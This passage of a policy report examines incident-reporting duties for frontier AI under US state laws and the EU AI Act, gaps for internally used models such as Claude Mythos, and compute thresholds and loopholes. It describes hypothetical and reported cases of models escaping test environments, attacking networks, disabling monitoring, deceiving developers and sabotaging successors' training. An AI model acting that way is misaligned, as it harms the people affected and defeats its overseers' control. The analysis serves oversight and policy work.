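| Escapes its developer's control and attacks a hospital's network, causing a patient's death | Report within five days for the cyberattack and ten for the death | Report, because loss of control caused a death |

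In the first three cases the model is plainly misaligned, but its developer either has no duty to report or can plausibly argue that it has none, and the duty becomes clear only when the patient dies.

### Deadlines and reports in the states

In California, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The New York General Business Law's *Section 1422* (2026) and the Illinois act both allow 72 hours. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois has postponed some other duties, including annual audits, until 2028. The act sets no later date for incident reports,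 so that duty should begin when the act takes effect in January 2027.

The reports can be very short. A developer gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. California and New York also ask whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Arnold and Llerena complain that such brief reports leave the important questions unanswered, such as how hard it was for a model to escape its test environment, or whether its instructions put it under strong pressure to cheat. The EU Code's root-cause analysis should answer more of these questions.

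The states keep the reports confidential and will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about them. California's first summary is due on 1 January 2027, New York's a year later and Illinois's a year after that. Until then, outsiders cannot tell how often the state triggers are met.

### Compute decides whose incidents count

Each of these laws requires only some AI developers to report incidents. The state laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the operations used for fine-tuning and other later modifications. The EU's duty covers systemic-risk models, a class that in practice starts at 10^25 FLOP.

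Suppose a developer loses control of a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and somebody dies. If the model is on the EU market, its provider must report the death to the AI Office. California and Illinois would encourage a report but not require one. If the developer had used 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the EU's duty would not apply either, unless the model had been classified as posing systemic risk in some other way, such as by designation.

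The three triggers therefore work together more than they serve as alternatives. A compute threshold determines which models are covered, and an event involving a covered model then creates the duty to report. A dangerous model that needed little compute can thus escape both the threshold and the incident duty.

Under the state laws, every frontier developer must report incidents, but the New York and Illinois penalties for failing to do so apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates' revenue. These developers face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

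### Noticing, classifying and judging the event

A developer can weaken a harm or behaviour trigger without lying, because the developer must notice the event, classify it, and often judge how serious it was.

The deadlines do little to make developers look for incidents. Suppose an engineer finds an altered log on 1 March, and a company review concludes on 20 March that the model had caused a critical safety incident. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident. If the engineer discovered it on 1 March, the report is due by 16 March, but if the company discovered it only when the review ended, the report is due by 4 April. Illinois starts its 72 hours when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so the report could be due by 4 March. The Illinois rule makes it harder to gain time by prolonging a review, but it does nothing about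 a company that never checks its logs.

The EU Code goes further by committing signatories to search police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases for signs of serious incidents, and to tell users and other companies how to report them. Signatories should also keep relevant records before any incident occurs, because evidence is often scattered or overwritten by the time a company learns of one. Searches of public sources are good at finding harm that somebody else has noticed, but they are unlikely to find a model that is hiding its actions inside the company's own systems.

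Deception is hard to classify because the state laws do not define it. Arnold and Llerena warn that the word is especially hard to apply if it depends on what an AI agent "intends". A model that bypasses a restriction may be deceiving its developer or just using every available means to finish its task. The EU Code has a more workable definition, based on behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, including deliberate underperformance in a test. But the Code sets no reporting deadline for deception, so its definition does not help developers covered by the state laws or create a behaviour trigger in Europe.

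A developer often cannot tell whether an episode reveals a greater risk of catastrophe until someone has investigated it. Arnold and Llerena argue that reports should produce this information rather than depend on it. The developer is the first to judge how serious an episode is, and officials may also set a high threshold for reporting. In August 2026, a California official said that OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

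These weaknesses can reinforce one another. Arnold and Llerena point out that if a duty to report depends on a risk assessment for which the law sets no minimum standard, a company has a reason to do the assessment badly or skip it. The EU Code tries to make honest reporting less risky for companies by not treating a report as an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this with EU data breach rules, under which a notification does not automatically lead to sanctions, but adds that it remains to be seen whether the principle will hold in practice.

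### The case for relying on events

These triggers are useful because they rest on something that happened. Training compute is a proxy for capability, which is only one factor in how dangerous a model is. A report that a model disabled its monitoring and hid this is direct evidence about the model's conduct, and it gives officials something specific to investigate. Arnold and Llerena argue that real incidents can help settle political and empirical disagreements about a technology whose risks are hard to predict.

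Incident duties also continue to apply after release. The EU Code applies them throughout a model's life, including to later versions that seem to require no new Article 52 notice.

Harm is also a useful trigger because people outside the company can see it. Hospital staff know when their network has gone down, even if they do not know why, whereas a company's training compute may be visible only in its own records. California, New York and Illinois all let members of the public report critical safety incidents. This makes a serious injury harder to conceal than a large training run, provided that someone connects the injury with the model. Outsiders are much less able to report that a model has deceived its developer, because the developer is usually the only witness.

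When used to find misalignment, a harm trigger will still raise false alarms, because not every injury comes from misalignment. It also works best if small harms come before large ones. The EU's rule could produce a warning after one death, in time to prevent the next, but the states' rule on catastrophic harm may produce none until more than 50 people are dead or badly hurt. A behaviour trigger could, in principle, provide real evidence early enough to act on it. The states have such a trigger only for deception, and under its last condition the duty to report begins only once the developer has shown a link to catastrophe.

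## Do these duties reach models that are never released?

Developers often use new models internally before releasing them, and they never release some models at all. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. The paper also cites METR's estimate from early 2026 that the best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones. If a duty to notify depends on release, a government may learn nothing about a model while it is used only internally.

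A misaligned model could do more damage when used inside a company than when released to the public. Kwon and Casper explain that companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and give internal models permissions that no customer gets. An internal model may be able to change experimental code, start training runs or direct other AI systems. If it were misaligned, it could interfere with the training of its successor. Outsiders would be unlikely to notice, because no customers or independent researchers use the model.

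### The market condition and the research exemption

Under *Article 2*, the EU AI Act applies to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market. For AI systems, meaning models combined with the software and tools that make them usable, it also applies when a provider puts the system into service. A company that keeps a model to itself has not obviously done either. Paragraph 8 also exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service, except for testing in real-world conditions.

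Yet the two-week period for an Article 52 notice can start before training ends, long before any release. The notice's purpose helps to reconcile the two rules. According to Recital 112, early notice helps the AI Office to "anticipate the placing on the market" of systemic-risk models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* likewise tells providers to notify the Commission of such models "to be placed on the EU market". A company that plans to sell a large model in Europe must therefore notify while the model is still in training. The difficult cases are companies that plan to keep a model in-house or have not decided whether to release it.

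Suppose a company finishes training a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP on 1 March and gives it to its own engineers. On 1 August it decides to sell the model in Europe, and it releases it there on 1 September. If the Act covers internal use, the notice is due during training at the latest, which gives the AI Office about six months' warning of the release. If only a planned release counts, the notice is due on 15 August, 17 days before the release. By then, most of the period in which the model had the widest permissions and the fewest safeguards would have passed. The second reading is also easy to exploit, because an outsider would struggle to disprove a company's statement that it has not yet decided what to do with a model.

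The Commission had said it would clarify how the duties apply during development. The guidelines that followed contain no significant explanation, according to *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Orrick.

### The case that the Act covers internal use

The main argument that these duties reach unreleased models rests on the EU AI Act's *Recital 97*. A model that does real work inside a company needs tools, permissions and an interface, so the company builds it into an AI system. The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for the provider's "own use in the Union". Under the recital, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". The duties for models would then apply even if nobody outside the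 company had used the model.

Pistillo finds this argument more persuasive than stretching the phrase "placing on the market" to include a company's use of its own model. Kwon and Casper also think it would bring most general-purpose models that companies use operationally under the Act. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that keeping a model in-house keeps it outside the Act.

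The recital then exempts models used for "purely internal processes", if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but adds that systemic-risk models should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations. In its 2024 questions and answers, the European Commission took these two statements together to mean that a systemic-risk model could not benefit from the exemption. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines are less clear. They list internal use as a way of placing a model on the market only where it is essential to a product or service or affects people's rights. That could still cover many internal uses, since a model that writes much of the code for a company's commercial chatbot is arguably essential to providing the chatbot.

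Pistillo also argues that the research exemption in paragraph 8 covers the work people do *on* a model before they deploy it, but not the work the model does *for* them afterwards. A separate exemption, in paragraph 6, covers models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads it narrowly: it would cover a model built to study how deception arises in AI, but not one that helps improve the company's products. The boundary is blurred because pure research may later shape products.

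This reading has two weaknesses. First, the third step of the argument appears only in a recital, and recitals help courts interpret a law's articles but do not create duties by themselves. Second, a model that only engineers in San Francisco use is not obviously for "own use in the Union", although giving it to colleagues in Dublin would change that. The Act also covers AI systems outside the EU if their output is used inside it, so Pistillo suggests that sending a system's research results to European staff could bring it under the Act. It is unclear how courts will interpret these territorial conditions, and Pistillo favours coverage but calls the whole matter an open question.

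### The case for exemption

In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters, of the think tank CEP, takes the opposite view of the July break-in at Hugging Face. Küsters argues that paragraph 8 exempted the activity because the model was unreleased and the test was internal. On this view, the duty to report serious incidents applies only to providers of models already on the market, and there was no clear channel for reporting the break-in to the AI Office. The gap would persist because companies run their most demanding tests before release.

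Two law firms also suggest that the Act may not cover some unreleased models. Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider* says the Act generally does not apply to a model used only internally, as long as the model is not essential to a product or service and does not affect individuals' rights. It does not mention the stricter rule for systemic-risk models. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* suggests that Anthropic could probably have relied on the research exemption for Claude Mythos.

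Kwon and Casper disagree with Küsters about incidents. They point out that the Code of Practice applies its reporting duties "along the entire model lifecycle", and conclude that regulators would hear of a serious cybersecurity breach even if the company never released the model. The Commission's guidelines lend some support, because they count a model's lifecycle from the start of the large pre-training run. But the duty falls on providers, and the Act defines a model's provider as someone who places it on the market. The argument therefore depends on whether using a model internally counts as placing it on the market.

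Whether these duties apply probably depends on what the model is doing. The case for coverage is fairly strong for a systemic-risk model that European staff use every day, and weak for one still being tested in a sealed environment. An escape from such an environment is harder to classify. The exemption excludes real-world testing, which might include an escape, but the wording of that exclusion suits a planned trial better than an accident. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told MLex (2026) that the Act cannot be read as creating "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. The Commission told MLex that internal use, including testing of the kind OpenAI and Anthropic did, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately.

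If the Commission does decide that the Act applies, some of its strongest powers, such as restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, will be of little use against a model that nobody can buy. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) lists all three among the Commission's powers.

### Claude Mythos from April to July 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave selected companies access through Project Glasswing so they could repair the flaws first. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, ran the model through a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. According to CMS, Mythos completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, and was the only model to have completed all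 32.

Farrell (2026) recounts in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* that the institute published its results within six days of the announcement, although it depended entirely on the company's goodwill. The Commission had a law but could not yet enforce it, and by May it had met with Anthropic four or five times and still had no access. It had staff to examine the model. The AI Office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

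At the end of May, Anthropic told the Commission it would let ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, join Project Glasswing, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June. A US export ban followed. MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reported that on 1 July the Commission confirmed that the invitation "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access" and promised to intensify the talks.

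An Article 52 notice sent during training would have given officials in Brussels an estimate of the model's compute before the public announcement, perhaps months before. They could have used the time to ask what Anthropic's tests were finding and to negotiate access before the matter became urgent. They would not have learned from the notice that Mythos could break into a simulated company network, which companies would receive the model, or whether it had misbehaved in testing. The notice also would not have given them access to the model.

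None of these accounts mentions an Article 52 notice for Mythos. This is weak evidence about whether Anthropic sent one, because providers do not have to publish their notices and there is no public list of systemic-risk models to check.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic had to send one. CMS has little doubt that Mythos would qualify as a systemic-risk model, but questions whether the EU had any authority over it at the time. Farrell reads the Act as applying from pre-training onwards to models that a company plans to deploy in the EU, so the answer would depend on whether Anthropic planned to deploy Mythos there. If it had no such plans, the answer would depend on whether use of the model by Anthropic or its partners counted as placing it on the EU market.

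### Internal-use summaries in California and New York

California and New York avoid much of this argument because their laws explicitly mention internal use. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Kwon and Casper describe the schedule in both states as quarterly, the most frequent reporting in any of the laws they compared. California's summaries go to its Office of Emergency Services, and New York's will go to an office within its Department of Financial Services.

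These filings address misalignment more directly than an Article 52 notice does. Each developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model will circumvent oversight. A state could therefore receive regular reports on that risk for an unreleased model, without waiting for an incident.

But the state receives only the developer's summary. Neither law requires the developer to include its test data or logs, or gives officials an independent way to check the summary. Both laws also require developers to review their risk assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines that word. Kwon and Casper give the example of a model that a company assesses in January and then changes every day in February by training it further and adding new tools. By March its abilities may be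 quite different, but if the company regards each change as minor, the state may hear nothing until the next quarterly summary.

The summaries are confidential. Kwon and Casper write that California officials may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, and that New York's office may pass them to other government bodies, including the state's attorney general. California's list does not include foreign authorities, so the AI Office could not count on seeing what a Californian company had told the state.

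The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the federal bill that Kwon and Casper examine, is weaker on this point. Its main sanction for noncompliance is a ban on deployment. The bill defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody, so the ban would have little effect on a company that never released its model.

### Calls to change the EU Act

EU lawmakers amended Article 2 in July 2026 but left the research exemption unchanged. Most calls for change have come from individual experts and one prominent lawmaker, and none is a formal legislative proposal.

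In April, Farrell suggested that a future revision should require public authorisation before a systemic-risk model goes on the market, as the EU already does for medicines and aircraft. This would give the authorities much more control over releases, but a company that kept its model in-house would have no reason to apply.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green who helped negotiate the Act in the European Parliament, told MLex in September that the Act "would need to be updated" if the research exemption really is broad enough to cover models that break out of their tests. He thinks the danger begins when the technology exists, not when the public can buy it, and that the Commission's plan to judge each incident separately does not give companies legal certainty.

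Küsters proposes a quicker remedy that would not require amending the Act. The Commission could explain, in the Code of Practice or in guidance on Article 55, how companies should report serious incidents in pre-release tests, or set up a separate channel for reporting them. Küsters compares this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as those involving certified aircraft. If the exemption is as broad as Küsters believes, however, reporting under such guidance would be voluntary, and lawmakers would have to change the Act to make it compulsory.

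## How well does training compute track dangerous capability?

The EU uses training compute to determine which developers must notify it, and both EU and state laws use compute to determine which developers must report incidents. A compute threshold is useful only if models above it can generally do more damage than models below it. Researchers have argued about whether this is true since governments adopted the first thresholds.

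### Why governments chose compute

The case for compute begins with scaling laws. Researchers trained many models of different sizes and found that a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, falls fairly predictably as training compute increases. Lower loss tends to come with greater capability. Heim and Koessler argue that greater capability increases the potential harm, because a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it pursues the wrong objective, and because more people will rely on it.

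*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates models' capabilities on a common scale and compares them with training compute. The relation is roughly a straight line if compute is on a logarithmic scale:

C = k × log F + b,

where C is capability, F is training compute in FLOP, k sets how much capability extra compute adds, and b reflects how good the developer's methods are. Going from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP therefore adds about as much capability as going from 10^24 to 10^25 did, although it takes ten times as many extra operations.

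Compute also has practical advantages. It is easy to calculate, a company can estimate it before training, and it rises with the cost of training, so a high threshold mostly affects companies that can afford to comply. Heim and Koessler accept that test results and risk estimates are better guides to danger, but nobody can obtain them before training. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* made a similar argument in 2024, warning that without a cheap first filter, developers would have to run thousands of expensive tests on models that predictably pose no risk.

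Heim and Koessler add that outsiders, such as the companies that rent out chips, can verify how much compute a developer used without learning its secrets. But according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no existing regime has an independent technical way to check that a reported figure is accurate or that a developer has disclosed all its relevant training runs.

Public estimates of training compute are a weak substitute. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute with a database of more than 3,700 AI models, grades its estimates as accurate to within a factor of three, ten or thirty. If an estimate of 5 × 10^25 FLOP has the lowest grade, the true figure could be anywhere from 1.7 × 10^24, well below the EU threshold, to 1.5 × 10^27.

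### How closely test scores follow compute

Many developers do not publish their training compute, so Epoch AI sometimes infers it from a model's benchmark scores. It checked this method on models whose compute it already knew, by leaving each one out in turn and estimating its compute from its scores. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The table gives four of the results.

| Model | Actual training compute (FLOP) | Compute inferred from its scores (FLOP) |
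|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 |

Qwen-2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was trained with about a fifth less compute than the EU threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, but its scores were typical of a model well above it. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released within two months of Qwen in 2024, used almost five times as much compute. Their scores suggested a less than twofold difference in compute, or about threefold in a version of the test that left out all the Llama 3 models. Llama 3.1-405B is still above the threshold, although better models have long since overtaken it.

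Qwen's discrepancy is no larger than the method's usual error, so the model is not an outlier. Given that error, compute is a good way to tell a model trained with 10^23 FLOP from one trained with 10^26, but a poor way to rank two models just either side of 10^25. Epoch AI fitted its curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. Including older, less efficient models would probably show a weaker relation between compute and capability.

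### The same compute buys more each year

Developers pay for compute, so they have an incentive to use less of it. In 2024 Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* contrasted this with banking law, which regulates banks more strictly as they grow. Banks generally want to grow, but no developer wants to spend more on compute for the same result. The essay's example was a model from the company Cohere that came a year after the original GPT-4 and outperformed it with about one eighteenth of the parameters.

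In the formula above, better methods raise b. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that b rose by about 0.3 units a year among the most capable models, so a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would be more capable each year. Lawmakers would have to keep lowering the compute threshold for it to match a constant level of capability.

It is much less clear how fast the compute threshold would have to fall. *The Closing Window* cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. EU negotiators settled on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in late 2023. If the annual factor is 3, a developer could match a 10^25 FLOP model from that time three years later with about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. If it is 60, the developer would need only 4.6 × 10^19 FLOP, which one A100 chip could supply in under two days. A 60-fold annual fall is not credible over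 three years. One contributor to the discussion in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* called the higher figure an overestimate, but thought 3 too low.

Small developers may also benefit less than such averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found evidence that two innovations could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. They were the switch to the transformer, the design behind most current language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both save proportionally more compute in large training runs than in small ones. If this is right, much of the past efficiency gain went to developers that were already above or near the thresholds. But the finding rests partly on extrapolation and covers a period before developers began training models to reason at length.

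Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model in cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so a government that learns of a dangerous hacking ability through a notice about a very large model may have only about half a year before that ability is available to anyone.

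This lag does not prove that the followers used less compute, because their budgets are growing too. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* provides better evidence. It found that frontier performance became available on consumer hardware within a year. A model has to be small to run on a home computer, and small models usually take far less compute to train.

### Compute spent after pre-training

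In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the compute used for pre-training. Fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of. They acknowledged that improvements after pre-training could raise capability as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, but thought it impractical to measure every round of improvement.

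Developers have since put much more effort into post-training. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, by concentrating on post-training a smaller model. Epoch AI expected compute to rise again with GPT-6, so the episode does not show that the largest developers have stopped scaling up. It supports the European Commission's decision to count fine-tuning as well as pre-training, but even a complete count would have wrongly ranked GPT-5 below GPT-4.5.

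A model also uses compute to answer questions. It may use more of this inference compute by reasoning at length before answering, or by making many attempts and combining them. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) describes how Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini when it repeatedly combined its own attempts. In Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the best score on its capability index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason at length before answering.

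No compute threshold takes inference compute into account. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, notes that neither the EU AI Act nor the 2023 US order attaches any duty to inference. In Ansari's hypothetical example, a capability needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in a model that makes up the difference at inference. The figures are invented, but a customer can in fact add inference compute months after the developer sent its notice, without changing the training compute originally counted.

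Extra inference can only partly replace training. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* explains that extra inference did little for earlier models and became more effective with reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. The EU rules require developers to count the compute used for that training. Inference also costs money each time someone uses the model, so an attacker with little money may not be able to use much of it. Larger models can use extra inference too, so it does not necessarily erase their advantage.

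The computer scientist Sara Hooker made a more fundamental objection in 2024, which Ansari summarises as saying that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable and that more compute does not always mean more risk. Heim and Koessler replied that her critique lacked nuance about the purpose of thresholds, since a threshold used as a first filter does not have to measure danger. Later evidence supports Hooker's claim that the relationship is unstable. It gives less support to the idea that more compute may not bring more capability, because a larger training run with the same methods still tends to produce a better model.

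### Different kinds of model

Compute is a worse guide to dangerous capability when comparing models that do different things. ESM3, which works with proteins, took about 10^24 FLOP to train, a tenth of the EU threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could still designate it as posing systemic risk under the criteria in Annex XIII, partly because of the kind of data it takes in and produces. The 2023 US order set a threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which would have covered ESM3 without a case-by-case decision.

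Conversely, Epoch AI believes that three video generators, OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 and Veo 3, each probably took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. Such models can produce convincing fakes, but there is no reason to expect them to hack computers or help design a pathogen as well as a language model of the same size. The Act might not even treat them as general-purpose models.

### How many models cross the threshold

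EU negotiators chose a threshold just below the training compute of the best model of the time, GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Epoch AI reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Training runs of GPT-4's size have become routine. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that a company with computing power equal to one million Nvidia H100 chips could carry out dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once, and that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The largest known data centre has the equivalent of 1.5 million and could perform 10^25 operations in less than four hours at the speed assumed in the Commission's sample calculation.

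Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many publicly released models would cross fixed training-compute thresholds. They projected the total compute available for AI, assumed that developers would use 30% to 40% of it to train released models, and divided that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. They started from the April 2025 count of about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26.

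| Models released by the end of 2028 | Median forecast | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 81 | 45 to 148 |

Kumar and Manning caution that these are not forecasts of how many models the EU will regulate. For example, some developers will not offer their models in Europe, and some companies may come under the Act by modifying other companies' models.

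Epoch AI's latest published list includes 33 models above 10^25, but its newest entries date from mid-2025. Epoch AI gives only nine of the compute estimates its highest grade, and another 22 models might also have crossed the threshold. The list is therefore consistent with Kumar and Manning's starting point but too old to test their forecast. The state laws use 10^26 to define the models they cover. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027, with plausible scenarios ranging from 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

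More recent reporting suggests that the number of models above the EU threshold is still rising quickly. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months. Most will be far less capable than the best models at the time. The threshold will therefore produce more and more false alarms, while still missing small, efficient models that would have been remarkable in 2023.

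### Raising the threshold or letting it move

Moving a fixed threshold can reduce only one of these errors at a time. Hyperdimensional argued in 2024 that if regulators kept raising the threshold, it would cover only the largest companies, and smaller ones would soon reach the same capabilities with less compute. If regulators left it where it was, much of the industry would end up under government oversight.

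Transformer preferred to raise the compute threshold. In its proposal, developers would test each new generation of the largest models, and if the tests found nothing dangerous, regulators could move the threshold up to the next generation. This makes sense for detecting a dangerous capability when it first appears, but raising the threshold after that would exempt smaller models that acquire the capability later. Transformer acknowledged that this was a harder question and set it aside. The procedure also depends on the tests being able to detect dangerous capabilities.

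Another proposal is a relative threshold, which covers every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning forecast that 14 to 16 new models a year would meet this condition from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% range of 6 to 35. A regulator could plan its staffing around such a steady number, but the forecast is steady partly because it assumes that developers will keep dividing compute among large and small models as they did before. Epoch AI's median projection is about 11 notable models near the largest run in 2030, but its scenarios range from 3 to 56.

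According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run was for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A relative threshold set at a tenth of that would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Only four of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list have estimates clearly above this threshold, and Grok 4, which is not on the list, would make five. Two more have estimates right at the threshold, and eight have no numerical estimate, so the total could be from five to fifteen. Newer models would add to the total, but a larger training run would also raise the threshold and remove some models already counted.

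To apply a relative threshold, a developer would need to know how much compute its rivals had used. Most developers keep this secret, so an authority would have to collect the figures and publish the threshold. One company's very large training run could also release all its competitors from the duty to notify, even though their models, including any that could help make a biological weapon, would be just as capable as before. A relative threshold therefore seems better suited to deciding which models officials should examine first than to deciding which ones are safe to ignore.

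*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the frontier as general-purpose systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best, regardless of the compute used to train them. This would include a model that matched its rivals with a fraction of their compute. But a developer cannot be sure how well a model performs until after training, so a duty based on this definition would lose most of the early warning that compute provides. Heim and Koessler discuss a compromise, effective compute, which adjusts the raw count for better methods. It would track risk more closely but is much harder to measure, as the range of estimates from 3 to 60 shows.

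### The dispute over 10^25

The European Commission can itself change the EU threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on local companies, and that experts including computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported revising it. The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025. In February 2026 it listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April it had not committed to a change, and it does not appear to have made one since.

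Of the 25 models on Epoch AI's list with numerical compute estimates, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 are above 10^26. Raising the EU threshold to that level would remove the presumption of systemic risk from GPT-4o, Llama 3.1-405B and both of the listed models from Mistral, the leading French developer. Some of these models may no longer deserve special attention, but the presumption would also not cover new models trained with the same compute, which would probably be considerably more capable.

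The pressure to raise the threshold comes mainly from the Article 55 duties that come with membership of the class. Estimating compute costs a company little, but those duties are much more expensive. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends designing each threshold around the policy's purpose and being ready to replace the metric as well as the number. By that standard, 10^25 is still defensible as a trigger for a short notice, but harder to defend as the sole test of which developers must carry the heavier duties.

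## Can a developer stay below the compute line?

A developer can avoid the duties that begin at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP by training with less compute, which usually produces a less capable model. Regulators have more trouble with a developer that lowers the counted compute without making the model less capable. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes four ways to do this: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing existing models, expanding a model after its first training, and using a lot of compute at inference. The European Commission's counting rules and California's SB 53, which both came after the paper, have closed some of the gaps.

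### Fine-tuning, expansion and inference

A developer could train a model to just under the threshold and then fine-tune it heavily. President Biden's 2023 order did not specify whether the compute used for fine-tuning counted. The EU and California now count it, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

Pistillo and Villalobos would have counted less. Most fine-tuning takes under 1% of the original compute and refines abilities the model already has, so they proposed counting it only above 15%. They derived that figure from a scaling law in which loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. Loss in the underlying data varied by about 1% at random, so they treated a 2% fall as the smallest reliable improvement. To achieve it, a developer needs

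0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times the original compute, or 14.4% more.

For a developer that fine-tunes its own model, counting all compute is simpler and doesn't create a second line to stay under. The EU is more lenient when another company does the fine-tuning. That company has to notify only if it uses more than a third of the original compute, which is over twice the level at which Pistillo and Villalobos expect a measurable gain in general ability. A developer cannot exploit this by hiring a contractor, because the European Commission treats work done on a provider's behalf as the provider's own. If several organisations build a model together, the Commission will usually regard the coordinator as the provider.

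Expansion means adding new, untrained parameters to an already trained model. The larger model learns faster than one trained from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos cite experiments in which this saved 20% to 76% of the compute. EU rules count the compute behind reused weights, so a developer that uses 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train a small model and another 6 × 10^24 to expand it has to report the total, 1.2 × 10^25. But the rules do not count the compute that expansion saves. If a model would have taken 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP from scratch and expansion halves that, the total is 8 × 10^24 and the developer does not have to notify. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest lowering the EU threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10^24, or even 2 × 10^24.

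No compute threshold counts inference. Pistillo and Villalobos propose converting unusually heavy inference into an equivalent amount of training compute and adding it to the total, but a developer that sends its notice before release doesn't yet know how much inference its customers will use.

### Distillation

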